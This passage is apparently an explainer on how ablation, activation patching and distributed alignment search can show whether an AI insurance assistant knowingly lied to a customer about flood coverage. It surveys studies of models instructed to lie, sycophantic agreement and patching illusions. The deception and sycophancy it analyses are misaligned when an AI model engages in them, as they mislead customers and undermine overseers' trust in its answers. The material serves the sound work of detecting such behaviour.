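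The other is a counterweight, a component that already opposes the signal in ordinary runs. Suppose the exclusion's signal directly lowers the logit for "Yes" by 3, and a later component that responds to the same signal raises it by 1. Removing the signal also removes the opposition to it, so the logit rises by 2, which correctly measures the signal's net effect. No component began compensating for the loss, although a rise of 2 instead of 3 makes it look that way.

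Ahmad and colleagues argue that counterweights explain self-repair. They studied true-or-false verdicts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect of a statement's truth on the verdict. They changed those neurons' signal in steps and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed. The contributions of 68 units changed in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. If the units were backups that switched on only when the signal failed, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped.

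This is good evidence that much apparent repair comes from weaker opposition. But Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights could make up a quite different share of other units. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, weaker suppression of the answer explained only part of the repair, and slightly more than half came from the remaining components contributing more to the right answer. An expert in the flood case therefore couldn't assume that the assistant has no backups.

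### What each result supports

If the answer changes after the removal, that is good evidence that the model was using whatever the expert removed, provided that removing the same number of random directions has much less effect and the model still answers other questions normally. How selective the removal was determines whether the expert removed the fact itself or something correlated with it.

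The direction of the change matters too. In the earlier example with two numbers, removing the truth signal from model B raised the chance of a false "Yes" from 73% to 95%, so the signal had been making the lie less likely. If the assistant had used the exclusion to compose its lie, removing the signal should make the lie less likely or change its wording. Both results would show that the signal influenced the assistant's answers, but only the second would suggest that it helped the assistant deceive. We can't tell from a flip rate of 27% or 6% whether a particular answer would have flipped.

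An unchanged answer supports much less by itself. To make it informative, the expert should show that newly trained probes, including non-linear ones, can't recover the exclusion at any layer between the removal and the answer. The expert also needs a case where the same removal does change the assistant's output, such as making it misstate the exclusion when other customers ask it to quote their policies. If the removal had that effect but did not change the chance of the disputed "Yes", the insurer would have a strong argument that the "Yes" came from a script. The customer could still rely on the comparison to the press officer.

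## How does activation patching test whether a truth signal was used?

Removing a truth signal can leave the assistant's activations in a state that no real policy would produce. Activation patching instead replaces the signal with a value the model computed on another input. In the flood case, an expert could take the assistant's signal for a policy that covers floods, copy it into the disputed conversation, and see whether the "Yes" changes.

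### Three runs

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the answer on the Colosseum prompt.

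The flood version would go as follows.

1. **Base run.** The expert runs the disputed conversation, with the policy that excludes floods, and records the logits.
2. **Source run.** The expert changes "does not cover flood damage" to "does also cover flood damage", leaves everything else alone, and records the activations. Swapping one word for another keeps the rest of the text at the same positions.
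3. **Patched run.** The expert runs the disputed conversation again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with its value from the source run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The usual measure is the log odds of "covered" over "not covered". Here that is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", written L:

total effect = L in the source run − L in the base run

patch effect = L in the patched run − L in the base run

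The total effect is the change in L that the changed clause causes through all routes in the network. If L is 1 in the base run, 5 in the source run and 4 in the patched run, the total effect is 4 and the patch effect is 3, so the patch reproduces 75% of the total. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses the same ratio, but with the logit for a single answer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises that a difference between two logits is often more informative than the probability of one token. A probability near 0 or 1 hardly changes even when the logits change a lot. For example, raising the log odds of "Yes" from 5 to 9 raises its probability only from 99.3% to 99.99%. The logit for "Yes" alone can also mislead, because a patch might raise the logits for both answers equally.

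The same work advises choosing two inputs that differ in a controlled way, since a patch can only test for what differs between them. For multiple-choice questions, Wong and colleagues used pairs that differed either in which option was correct or in which letter stood for the correct option. Their probes suggested that the models select an option soon after reading the list but represent its letter only later, close to the answer. A patch could therefore affect the letter without affecting the model's judgement of which option is right.

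In the flood case, the expert can test the effect of the fact by using a source run with a different clause, or test the effect of the instructions by keeping the clause the same and adding an instruction to be honest. If the expert changed both at once, nobody could say which had changed the answer.

### Copying everything or one direction

Whole-state patching copies the entire activation at a chosen layer and position. Patching the changed word before the first layer turns the base prompt into the source prompt, so it reproduces the total effect. Patching the last position after the final layer copies the source run's answer, because the model computes its logits from that activation alone. Neither result provides evidence about a truth signal, so researchers patch the layers and positions in between to find where the information leaves the clause and where it arrives.

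A whole-state patch also copies anything else that differs between the runs, including any preparation for saying "Yes". Subspace patching copies only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions. For a single direction v of length 1, with h_b the base activation and h_s the source activation, the patched activation is

h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v

The activation from the ablation example is h_b = (−4, −2), and v = (0.6, 0.8). Its reading along v is −4, which means "not covered". If the source activation is (2, 1), its reading is 2, so the formula adds 6v to h_b and gives (−0.4, 2.8). The reading is now 2, as in the source run, and the part perpendicular to v hasn't changed.

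With steering, the expert would have had to choose how hard to push. Here the size of the change, 6, comes from the two runs, so it matches the difference the clause makes. The direction of the push also varies from pair to pair. If the source policy excluded floods and the base policy covered them, the same formula would push towards "not covered". This greatly reduces a problem with steering, where a constant push favours one answer.

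### Learning which direction to copy

The expert could use a probe's direction for v, as Wong and colleagues did in some of their experiments. But a direction that separates true from false statements well can have little effect on the model's answers. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns v from the effects of patching.

DAS starts with a hypothesis about how the model works. For an honest assistant, the hypothesis might be that one variable represents whether the policy covers floods, and that the model answers "Yes" if it does and "No" if it doesn't. For any pair of base and source prompts, the hypothesis predicts the model's answer to the base prompt when the variable takes its value from the source prompt. Over many pairs, DAS patches along a trial direction, compares the model's answer with the prediction, and adjusts the direction to bring them closer.

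*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the patch as rotating both activations, swapping part of the source into the base, and rotating back. In the example above, the rotation makes the reading along v the first number, so the base activation becomes (−4, 2) and the source activation becomes (2, −1). Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (2, 2), and rotating back gives (−0.4, 2.8), the same result as the formula. DAS swaps several of the rotated numbers to copy a signal spread over several directions.

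Researchers judge the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. If it does so on 170 of 200 new pairs, the accuracy is 85%. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the hypothesis is an exact description of the model only if every interchange intervention on the hypothesised variable produces the same output as the matching intervention inside the network.

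The score depends on which pairs are tested. If both policies in a pair cover floods, the hypothesis predicts no change, so a patch that does nothing gets the pair right. If the assistant is honest and half of the test pairs are like this, such a patch would score 50%. The expert should therefore report the score for pairs with different answers separately.

DAS also searches for any direction that changes the answer as predicted, so it may find one that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs. It would be safer to learn the direction from honest conversations about other policies and then apply it, unchanged, to the disputed one.

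### Readable in one place, used in another

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows how much the location of a patch matters in a model that counts shapes. The model is a vision transformer, which divides an image into tiles and processes each tile as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the tiles, and the model computes its answer from that token. Huang and Chang trained the model on images of one to ten black shapes until it counted the shapes correctly in every test image.

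They then took an image with two shapes, A and B, and made a second version without B. Although A appears in both images, copying its middle-layer activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the model's count from 1 to 2. Copying in the other direction changed the count from 2 to 1. Linear probes recovered the count only weakly from the shapes' tokens in these layers.

In the final layers, the probes read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang found the same patterns across 20 pairs of images.

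Attention may carry information about the count from the shapes' tokens to the CLS token during the middle layers. By the final layers, the CLS token would already have that information, so changing the shapes' tokens would be too late. Patching the CLS token in the middle layers has no effect, perhaps because attention is still adding information to it.

The finding about weakly readable tokens is less surprising than it sounds, because the activations may have carried something vaguer than the exact count, such as a sign that other shapes were present. A probe trained on exact counts would read that poorly. Copying one shape's activation from an image with three shapes into an image of that shape alone raised the count from 1 to 2, but never to 3, which fits this explanation.

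This is one small image model, but language models also move information between positions. So a late patch at the flood clause, like a late ablation, could miss a signal that the assistant had already used.

### What each account predicts

Suppose the expert finds the right place and direction and changes the represented fact from "not covered" to "covered". The result depends on how the assistant came to say "Yes".

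If the assistant lied by stating the opposite of what it represented, patching should change the "Yes" to "No". If it lied to keep the customer from cancelling, the patched reply would still begin with "Yes", and only the later wording might change. The expert should therefore let the assistant finish its reply, or patch it while it answers a question such as "What does my policy say about floods?"

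The exclusion may instead have made the assistant more likely to answer "No", but not by enough to overcome its tendency to agree. In model B, for example, changing the truth signal from −2 to 2 raises the log odds of "Yes" from 1 to 5, but the customer would probably see "Yes" both times.

If the "Yes" was a scripted line, as in model A, the log odds would stay at 3. They would also hardly move if the assistant had misread the policy, because its signal would already encode "covered" and the patch would replace it with nearly the same value.

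A second patch can show whether the assistant was reciting a script or had misread the clause. The expert copies the truth signal from a conversation in which the assistant correctly tells a customer that her policy excludes floods into the disputed conversation. The assistant should now answer "No" if it had misread the clause, but still answer "Yes" if it was reciting a script.

| Account of the "Yes" | Signal in the disputed run | After copying in "covered" | After copying in "not covered" |
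|---|---|---|---|
| Lie that reverses the truth | Not covered | Becomes "No" | No change |
| Lie to keep the customer | Not covered | Stays "Yes", but the wording may change | No change |
| Truth outweighed by a habit of agreeing | Not covered | "Yes" becomes more likely | No change |
| Scripted line | Not covered | No change | No change |
| Honest misreading | Covered | No change | Becomes "No" |

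A null result from the first patch therefore doesn't rule out that the assistant knowingly asserted a falsehood. The assistant may have made an honest mistake, or, like the press officer, it may have recited a script while internally representing it as false.

Jayabahu's game provides real examples of a dependent lie and a fixed answer. He trained the same Llama model twice with different settings. One version told rivals the opposite of the secret bit on every trial. The other gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so its answer was false on 46.5% of trials. Probes trained on both allies and rivals decoded the bit with an AUROC of 1.000 in both versions, so their results could not distinguish the two.

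Changing the bit in the prompt does distinguish the two versions, because it reverses the first version's answers to rivals but does not change the second version's answers. This test measures the bit's total effect and requires no access to activations, so an expert in the flood case should begin by editing the clause and rerunning the conversation. Patching becomes necessary when several explanations fit the visible answer, as they do for "Yes" here, or when the expert needs to know which internal signal caused the change in the answer.

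### Patching studies of false answers

The closest recent experiments mostly change whether the model is pressured to answer falsely, not the fact it would be lying about. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether statements were true or false, with instructions either to be honest or to lie. They then copied the outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones, using 20 different instructions to lie and up to 100 examples for each.

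Most heads had little or no effect when patched alone. When Yang and colleagues patched the most influential heads together, a handful in the middle layers produced most of the shift towards false answers. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads produced almost no shift.

The copied values were averages over lying runs, so they probably carried the instruction to lie but little information about any particular statement. To answer wrongly about both true and false statements, the patched model would have to take each statement's truth value from the honest run and reverse it, so its lies would depend on that truth value.

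Their measurements of the truth direction fit this account. In the early layers, true and false statements separated along nearly the same direction whether the model was honest or lying. From about layer 9, the honest and lying directions turned apart, and by the later layers they were nearly opposite. Patching the influential heads produced both this turn and the false answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the turn and the false answers share a cause, not that the turn causes the lie. They also found a similar turn when the model described a scene from another person's viewpoint, so the turn alone isn't a sign of deception.

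An expert who learned a truth direction from honest conversations would need to account for this rotation. A complete reversal would not affect the patch, because replacing v with −v in the patching formula gives the same result. But in layers where the honest and lying directions are perpendicular, a patch along the honest direction could miss most of the signal in a lying run and show no effect even if the model used that signal.

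Other studies examine sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. It resembles the flood case in which a habit of agreeing outweighs the truth. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads in 12 models (1.5 to 72 billion parameters) by how much their output changed between true and false statements, and again by how much it changed between users' correct and incorrect opinions. In the median model, 67% of the top heads appeared on both lists.

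Pandey tested the shared heads with path patching, which copies a signal only along the connection from one component to another. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, patching the connections from the shared heads restored 90–102% of the difference between the two runs in each pair, while patching those from other heads restored almost none. This held for pairs of true and false statements, correct and incorrect opinions, and instructions to be honest or to lie.

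In the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, setting the shared heads' outputs to zero raised the rate of agreement with false opinions from 28% to 81%. Accuracy at judging plain statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently made the model less likely to agree with false opinions.

The title overstates this result. The rise from 28% to 81% comes from cases where the model had been resisting. It doesn't show that the model registered the error in the 28% of cases where it already agreed, which are the ones that resemble the disputed "Yes". Pandey also uses "lying" for a signal that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about knowledge or intent.

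*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a different picture of those cases. Wang and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with and without an incorrect opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". Seven models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. The team then converted Llama-3.1-8B's intermediate activations into scores for the four options, and found that when the opinion was present, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct one. The two findings are compatible, because a model could represent an opinion as wrong without ever favouring the right answer. But they make it unsafe to assume that a sycophantic model had settled on the correct answer before agreeing with the user.

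Wang and colleagues also patched whole activations between the two kinds of prompt. Copying from the plain prompt reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. They present this as evidence that late-layer representations cause sycophancy. However, they patched layer 32, Llama's last, so they were copying something very close to the answer itself. Patching around layers 16 to 19, where the scores for the two prompts began to diverge, would give better evidence of how the opinion took effect.

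In the flood case, the best place to patch may be earlier than the last position. When Huan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to lie, much of the computation seemed to happen at the formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. Information from the subject of the question reached those tokens at around layer 10, and information from the instruction to lie reached them at around layers 11 and 12. The result then moved to the last position at around layer 13. Huan and colleagues found this by blocking connections and setting outputs to zero, not by patching, but their results suggest where a patch could intervene while the model is still forming a lie.

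The customer needs a test that keeps the instruction to deceive fixed and changes only the fact inside the lying run, and none of these experiments does that. Her expert would keep the insurer's instructions, change the clause, and copy the truth signal at the formatting tokens and the last position, one layer at a time. As a control, the expert would copy the same direction from unrelated conversations, much as *The Point of No Return* (2026) did when studying when models commit to a deception. If those copies changed the "Yes" just as often, the effect would have little to do with the flood clause.

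## How can a successful patch mislead?

Suppose the customer's expert searches for a direction that carries the truth signal, copies its value for "covered" into the disputed conversation, and sees the answer change from "Yes" to "No". A lie that reverses the truth would produce this result. But the search selected for directions that produce it, so the expert may have found a patching illusion, a direction that changes the answer by a route the assistant doesn't use when nobody intervenes.

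### An effect made from two idle parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x and computes three hidden numbers and an output:

H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x

output = 2 × H2 + H3

The output always equals x, and H3 carries x to the output. H1 also contains x, but the output formula does not include H1. H2 could change the output, but it is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues would call H1 disconnected and H2 dormant.

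We run the network with x = 1 and patch in values from a run with x = 5. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) in the base run and (5, 0, 5) in the source run.

| Direction patched | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| H1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| H2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of H1 and H2, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row follows from the formula for subspace patching. The reading along the mixed direction is 5/√2 in the source run and 1/√2 in the base run. The patch multiplies the difference, 4/√2, by the direction, which gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

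Patching H1 or H2 alone doesn't change the output, but patching their mixture does, because H1 differs between the two runs and H2 passes that difference to the output. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the mixed direction carries x through the network, although H3 actually carries it and stayed at 1.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in the language model GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that record the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use this information to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups and seems to contribute almost nothing.

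They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream. They then patched along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A successful patch should give the wrong name the higher logit, so they measured how much each patch reduced the difference between the two names' logits. A reduction of 100% makes the logits equal, and a larger one puts the wrong name's logit above the correct name's.

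| What they patched | Cut in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

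Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but copying only one direction of that activation removed nearly half of the preference. On a typical sentence, the odds in favour of the right name would fall from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1.

The MLP can contain many parts like H1. Its last matrix maps 3,072 internal activation values to 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation don't affect the MLP's output. If the learned direction works in the ordinary way, removing the part that lies in those dimensions should make no difference, but removing it eliminated most of the patch's effect. The residual stream has no equally exact test because many later components read from it. For the direction learned there, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three of the heads that pick the name can't read, and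 most of the effect remained.

They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This makes it hard to believe that GPT-2 had learned to pass the names' order through that MLP. They expect the same problem in any MLP between a component that writes a signal to the residual stream and one that reads it.

Their experiment with facts is closer to the flood case. In the larger GPT2-XL, they learned directions that, when patched, changed the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues link this to a method that overwrites a fact by editing an MLP's weights. Other researchers had found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, which an idle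 route can explain. So an expert who could make the assistant misstate the exclusion by editing one layer wouldn't have shown that the layer stored the exclusion.

### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main objection is that H3, the plainly correct direction in the small network, fails the same test. The part of H3 that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so H3 would count as an illusion too.

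The figure of 1.8 comes from using the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2) without scaling it. The patching formula is for directions of length 1, and this one has a length of about 0.45. Scaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, and H3 passes. Wu and colleagues mistakenly say in a footnote that scaling would make H3 look even worse.

But their conclusion about the small network still holds. The network's output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), so H3 and the illusory mixture both reduce to that direction once we remove everything that doesn't affect the output. Both pass with scaling, and the mixture gives 2.6 without it, which is better than H3. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network. It is more useful in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and the learned directions in the MLP and the residual stream got very different results.

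Wu and colleagues also point out that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore. A direction fitted to real activations will often include some of that variation, so it can have a disconnected part without being faulty. An experimenter should worry if the patch stops working when that part is removed.

The GPT-2 result could also mean that the MLP contains two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but consider it unlikely, partly because strong signals that cancel almost exactly would have to be common. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of this as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". Which description is better hardly matters for the customer, because if two truth signals in an MLP cancelled out in the disputed conversation,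 that MLP's net contribution to the "Yes" was the same as if it had carried neither.

The size of the effects is also disputed. In the name task, patches inside the MLP flipped between 0% and 4.2% of answers, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. In their own work on another task, success rates were around 85%. They add that a percentage cut in the logit difference can exaggerate a patch's effect, because moving a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a cut of about 50%. GPT-2's typical odds are 33 to 1, far from the nearly even odds in that example, and Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of this size would reliably change the answer. Still, a reader who saw only the 46.7% figure would probably think the patch often changed the model's answer.

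Wu and colleagues' criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that just pushed the model towards "Rome" would have scored perfectly. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on others. The same mistake could easily happen in the flood case, because there is only one disputed conversation. If the expert trained a direction on that conversation, it could change the model's "Yes" to "No" without having anything to do with floods.

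### Searches that can find anything

DAS searches only for straight directions. An expert could instead use a non-linear function to translate the activations into new variables, swap one, and translate back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on this function, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

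In experiments on the name task, flexible functions reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (the share of patches that produce the predicted answer) in untrained language models with random weights. Such functions also matched the task's algorithm to the smallest models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task. With a flexible enough function, then, the customer's expert could fit the assistant to a lie, the insurer's expert could fit it to an honest misreading, and both could report high scores.

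Hewitt and Liang found a similar problem with flexible probes, which could learn random labels. The proof doesn't apply to linear functions, so restricting the search to them helps, but some information in neural networks seems to be stored non-linearly, and a linear search could miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. They did find that a perfect match required less complex functions as a model trained, so an expert could at least report how complex a function was needed and whether it worked equally well on an untrained copy.

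### Activations that no input produces

In the three-number network, the illusory patch set H2 to 2, a value it never has in ordinary runs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that patches often create unnatural activations. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Grant and colleagues found departures like this with three common kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS.

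Many of these departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 5 to 2 makes no difference, even if 2 never occurs naturally alongside the model's other numbers.

Grant and colleagues call others pernicious because they activate a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. In one of their examples, a small network has two classes of input, A and B. One of its units adds the first two numbers of an activation, subtracts the other two, and passes on the result only if it is positive.

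| Activation | Class | Sum | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | −2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | B, after adding the average difference between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The change turns the third activation into the one in the last row, and the network now classifies it as A. Only the previously silent unit responds, so the network reaches the expected answer by a route it never uses for real members of A. This happens even though the experimenter added exactly the average gap between the classes, so keeping a push to its natural size, as recommended earlier for steering, reduces the risk of an illusion but doesn't remove it.

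A pernicious departure can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the patched network answers A as expected when another input is low. When that input is somewhat higher, the network gives a third answer, even though the input would normally be too low to cause it. Similarly, a patch that seems to change only the assistant's belief about floods might disrupt its answers to customers who ask about something else. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in several contexts.

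They stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. An unnatural route is good enough if the customer's expert claims only that someone could make the assistant say "No", but not if the expert claims to explain why the assistant said "Yes".

### Why a part can do more than the whole

In the GPT-2 experiment, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole residual stream (123.6%). That seems odd, because the whole contains the part. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how it happens. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w record how much the measured output rises per unit of each number. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by about

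(d·Δ) × (d·w)

while copying the whole activation changes it by about w·Δ. If we split the activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. So one part can exceed the whole only when the remaining parts push the output back.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying both numbers raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w raises it by 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than copying both numbers because it also changes the second number, which was the same in both runs. If w is (0, 1) instead, the output doesn't depend on the only number that differs between the runs, so copying both has no effect. Patching along the new halfway direction still raises the output by 0.5, by the same mechanism as the illusion in the small network.

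Training that rewards larger effects will favour such directions. In the three-number network, the formula implies that the best direction would raise the output from 1 to about 9.3, well above the source run's output of 5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS patches with copying the whole activation in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last activation before the output. Copying all of it reproduces the source run's output exactly, so the network's own computation can't explain a larger effect. With its usual training objective, DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3.0, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting directions but rewarded DAS for matching the effect of copying the whole activation, it typically ended within about 3% of that effect, so most of the excess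 came from the usual training objective.

At 16,489 of 18,221 places in six smaller models, patching a direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation. One example measured whether the model would call a film great or terrible after a review that ended "I cherished it". Replacing the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of changing the review itself, while patching the learned direction there produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later layers' attention patterns fixed, the learned direction's effect dropped to 9%, so it had worked mainly by changing how much later positions attended to that word.

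At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total. But an expert who tries hundreds of places and reports the most impressive result could still mislead, because that result may be far above the median.

To guard against this, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting the effect of whole-state patching next to every learned effect. If the learned effect is larger, the excess should count as a product of the training. If whole-state patching has no effect, a learned effect shouldn't count as evidence that the model uses that place. The check takes little compute, at most five patched runs per pair of inputs. But it compares only the sizes of the effects, so it would miss the illusory mixture in the three-number network,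 which changes the output by 4, exactly as much as copying everything.

### How common are illusions?

Researchers usually can't tell which successful patches are illusions, because they don't know the model's true mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. If a patch stopped working when Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on two tasks. In one, the models chose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other they chose "he" or "she" for people such as kings.

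On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways involved new units or drove existing neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mostly on those pathways. On the "is" or "are" task, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen designed the pathways to be easy to trigger, so these figures show how a search behaves when a shortcut exists but can't be used to estimate how often one exists.

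Measuring how far the patched activation is from natural ones failed to detect illusions. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21–0.46, so patches that succeeded by the wrong mechanism tended to look more natural than those that succeeded by the right one. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer with a small, ordinary-looking change in activation, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

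A detector applied further downstream worked better. It records the range of each later MLP neuron in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then repeats the patched run with every neuron held within its range and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It identified patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism with an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also checked combinations reached 0.73–0.85 in most of those cases, but no version worked reliably on Qwen's pronouns.

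They then applied the detector to the same models without planted pathways. Among successful patches of the usual kinds, at most 0.8% relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception was a search in which they barred DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the main directions in which activations vary. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of this search's successes on "is" or "are" looked suspicious, but there were only about 155 successes, and nobody can confirm that the model had used the wrong mechanism.

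Pathways that push neurons out of range are probably uncommon, given the low rate that Liu and Chen report. When such pathways were planted, the same check caught 80–94% of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. But it caught at most 2.6% of those that worked through unusual combinations. It also covered only MLP neurons at the last position, so the low rate does not account for attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that holding attention patterns fixed removed 58% of DAS's total excess over whole-state patching.

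### A script that looks like a lie

Model A, the invented model that recites its script, shows what an illusion could do in the flood case. Its activation before the disputed answer is (−2, 3). The first number encodes the truth, and the second encodes the call for reassurance, which is the only one that affects the answer. In a source run with a policy that covers floods, the activation is (2, 3).

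| What the expert copies from the source run | Activation afterwards | Chance of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 3) | 95% |
| The truth direction, or the whole activation | (2, 3) | 95% |
| The direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 73% |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 5) | 99% |

Patching along either (1, −1)/√2 or (1, 1)/√2 uses the difference in the truth number to change the number for reassurance. With (1, −1)/√2, copying in "covered" makes the assistant less likely to say "Yes", which wrongly suggests a lie that reverses the truth. With (1, 1)/√2, it makes "Yes" more likely, which wrongly suggests that a habit of agreeing had outweighed an honest signal. DAS would find whichever direction fitted the hypothesis the expert gave it. If the truth numbers were −5 and 5 instead of −2 and 2, the (1, −1)/√2 patch would cut the chance of "Yes" to 12%.

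Copying the whole activation reveals the problem, because the chance of "Yes" stays at 95%. Editing the clause in the prompt and rerunning the conversation also reveals it, because for this model the edit would change nothing.

Other illusions would do the customer less harm. The three-number network does use x, and GPT-2 does use the order of the names, so the illusory patches misidentified only where that information travelled. Similarly, if editing the clause changes the disputed answer, the exclusion influenced the answer by some route, and an illusion would mislead the expert only about which one. She would still have to show that the route involved a signal for "my answer is false", and a patch in the wrong place can't show that.

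An illusory patch could also affect the weaker claim that the truth was available to the assistant, because it could make a truth signal look available even if nothing in the model ever reads it.

None of these six papers appears to have tested a truth direction. Their experiments with language models mostly use names, grammar, pronouns, places and film reviews. The truth directions discussed earlier may be less exposed to this problem than the directions in these papers, because most of them came from probes or average differences rather than from a search for large effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz excluded the name task, patching along an average difference in the smaller models had 0.88 times the summed effect of patching the whole state. But that result is for patching, and many of the truth experiments used steering.

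### What a patching report should contain

An expert who presents a successful patch as evidence about the flood answer should be able to supply the following.

1. The result of editing the clause and rerunning the conversation, including any change in the wording of the reply. If the edit changes neither the odds of "Yes" nor the wording, a learned patch that changes them needs a very good explanation.

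2. A direction learned from other policies and tested on policies and phrasings that the search never saw, before the expert applies it unchanged to the disputed conversation. The report should say how many layers, positions and directions the expert tried.

3. The effect of copying the whole activation at the same place on the same pairs, alone and together with one other part of the text. A learned effect smaller than this is not a bad sign, because the signal may be spread over several places. The expert shouldn't count any excess as evidence about the assistant.

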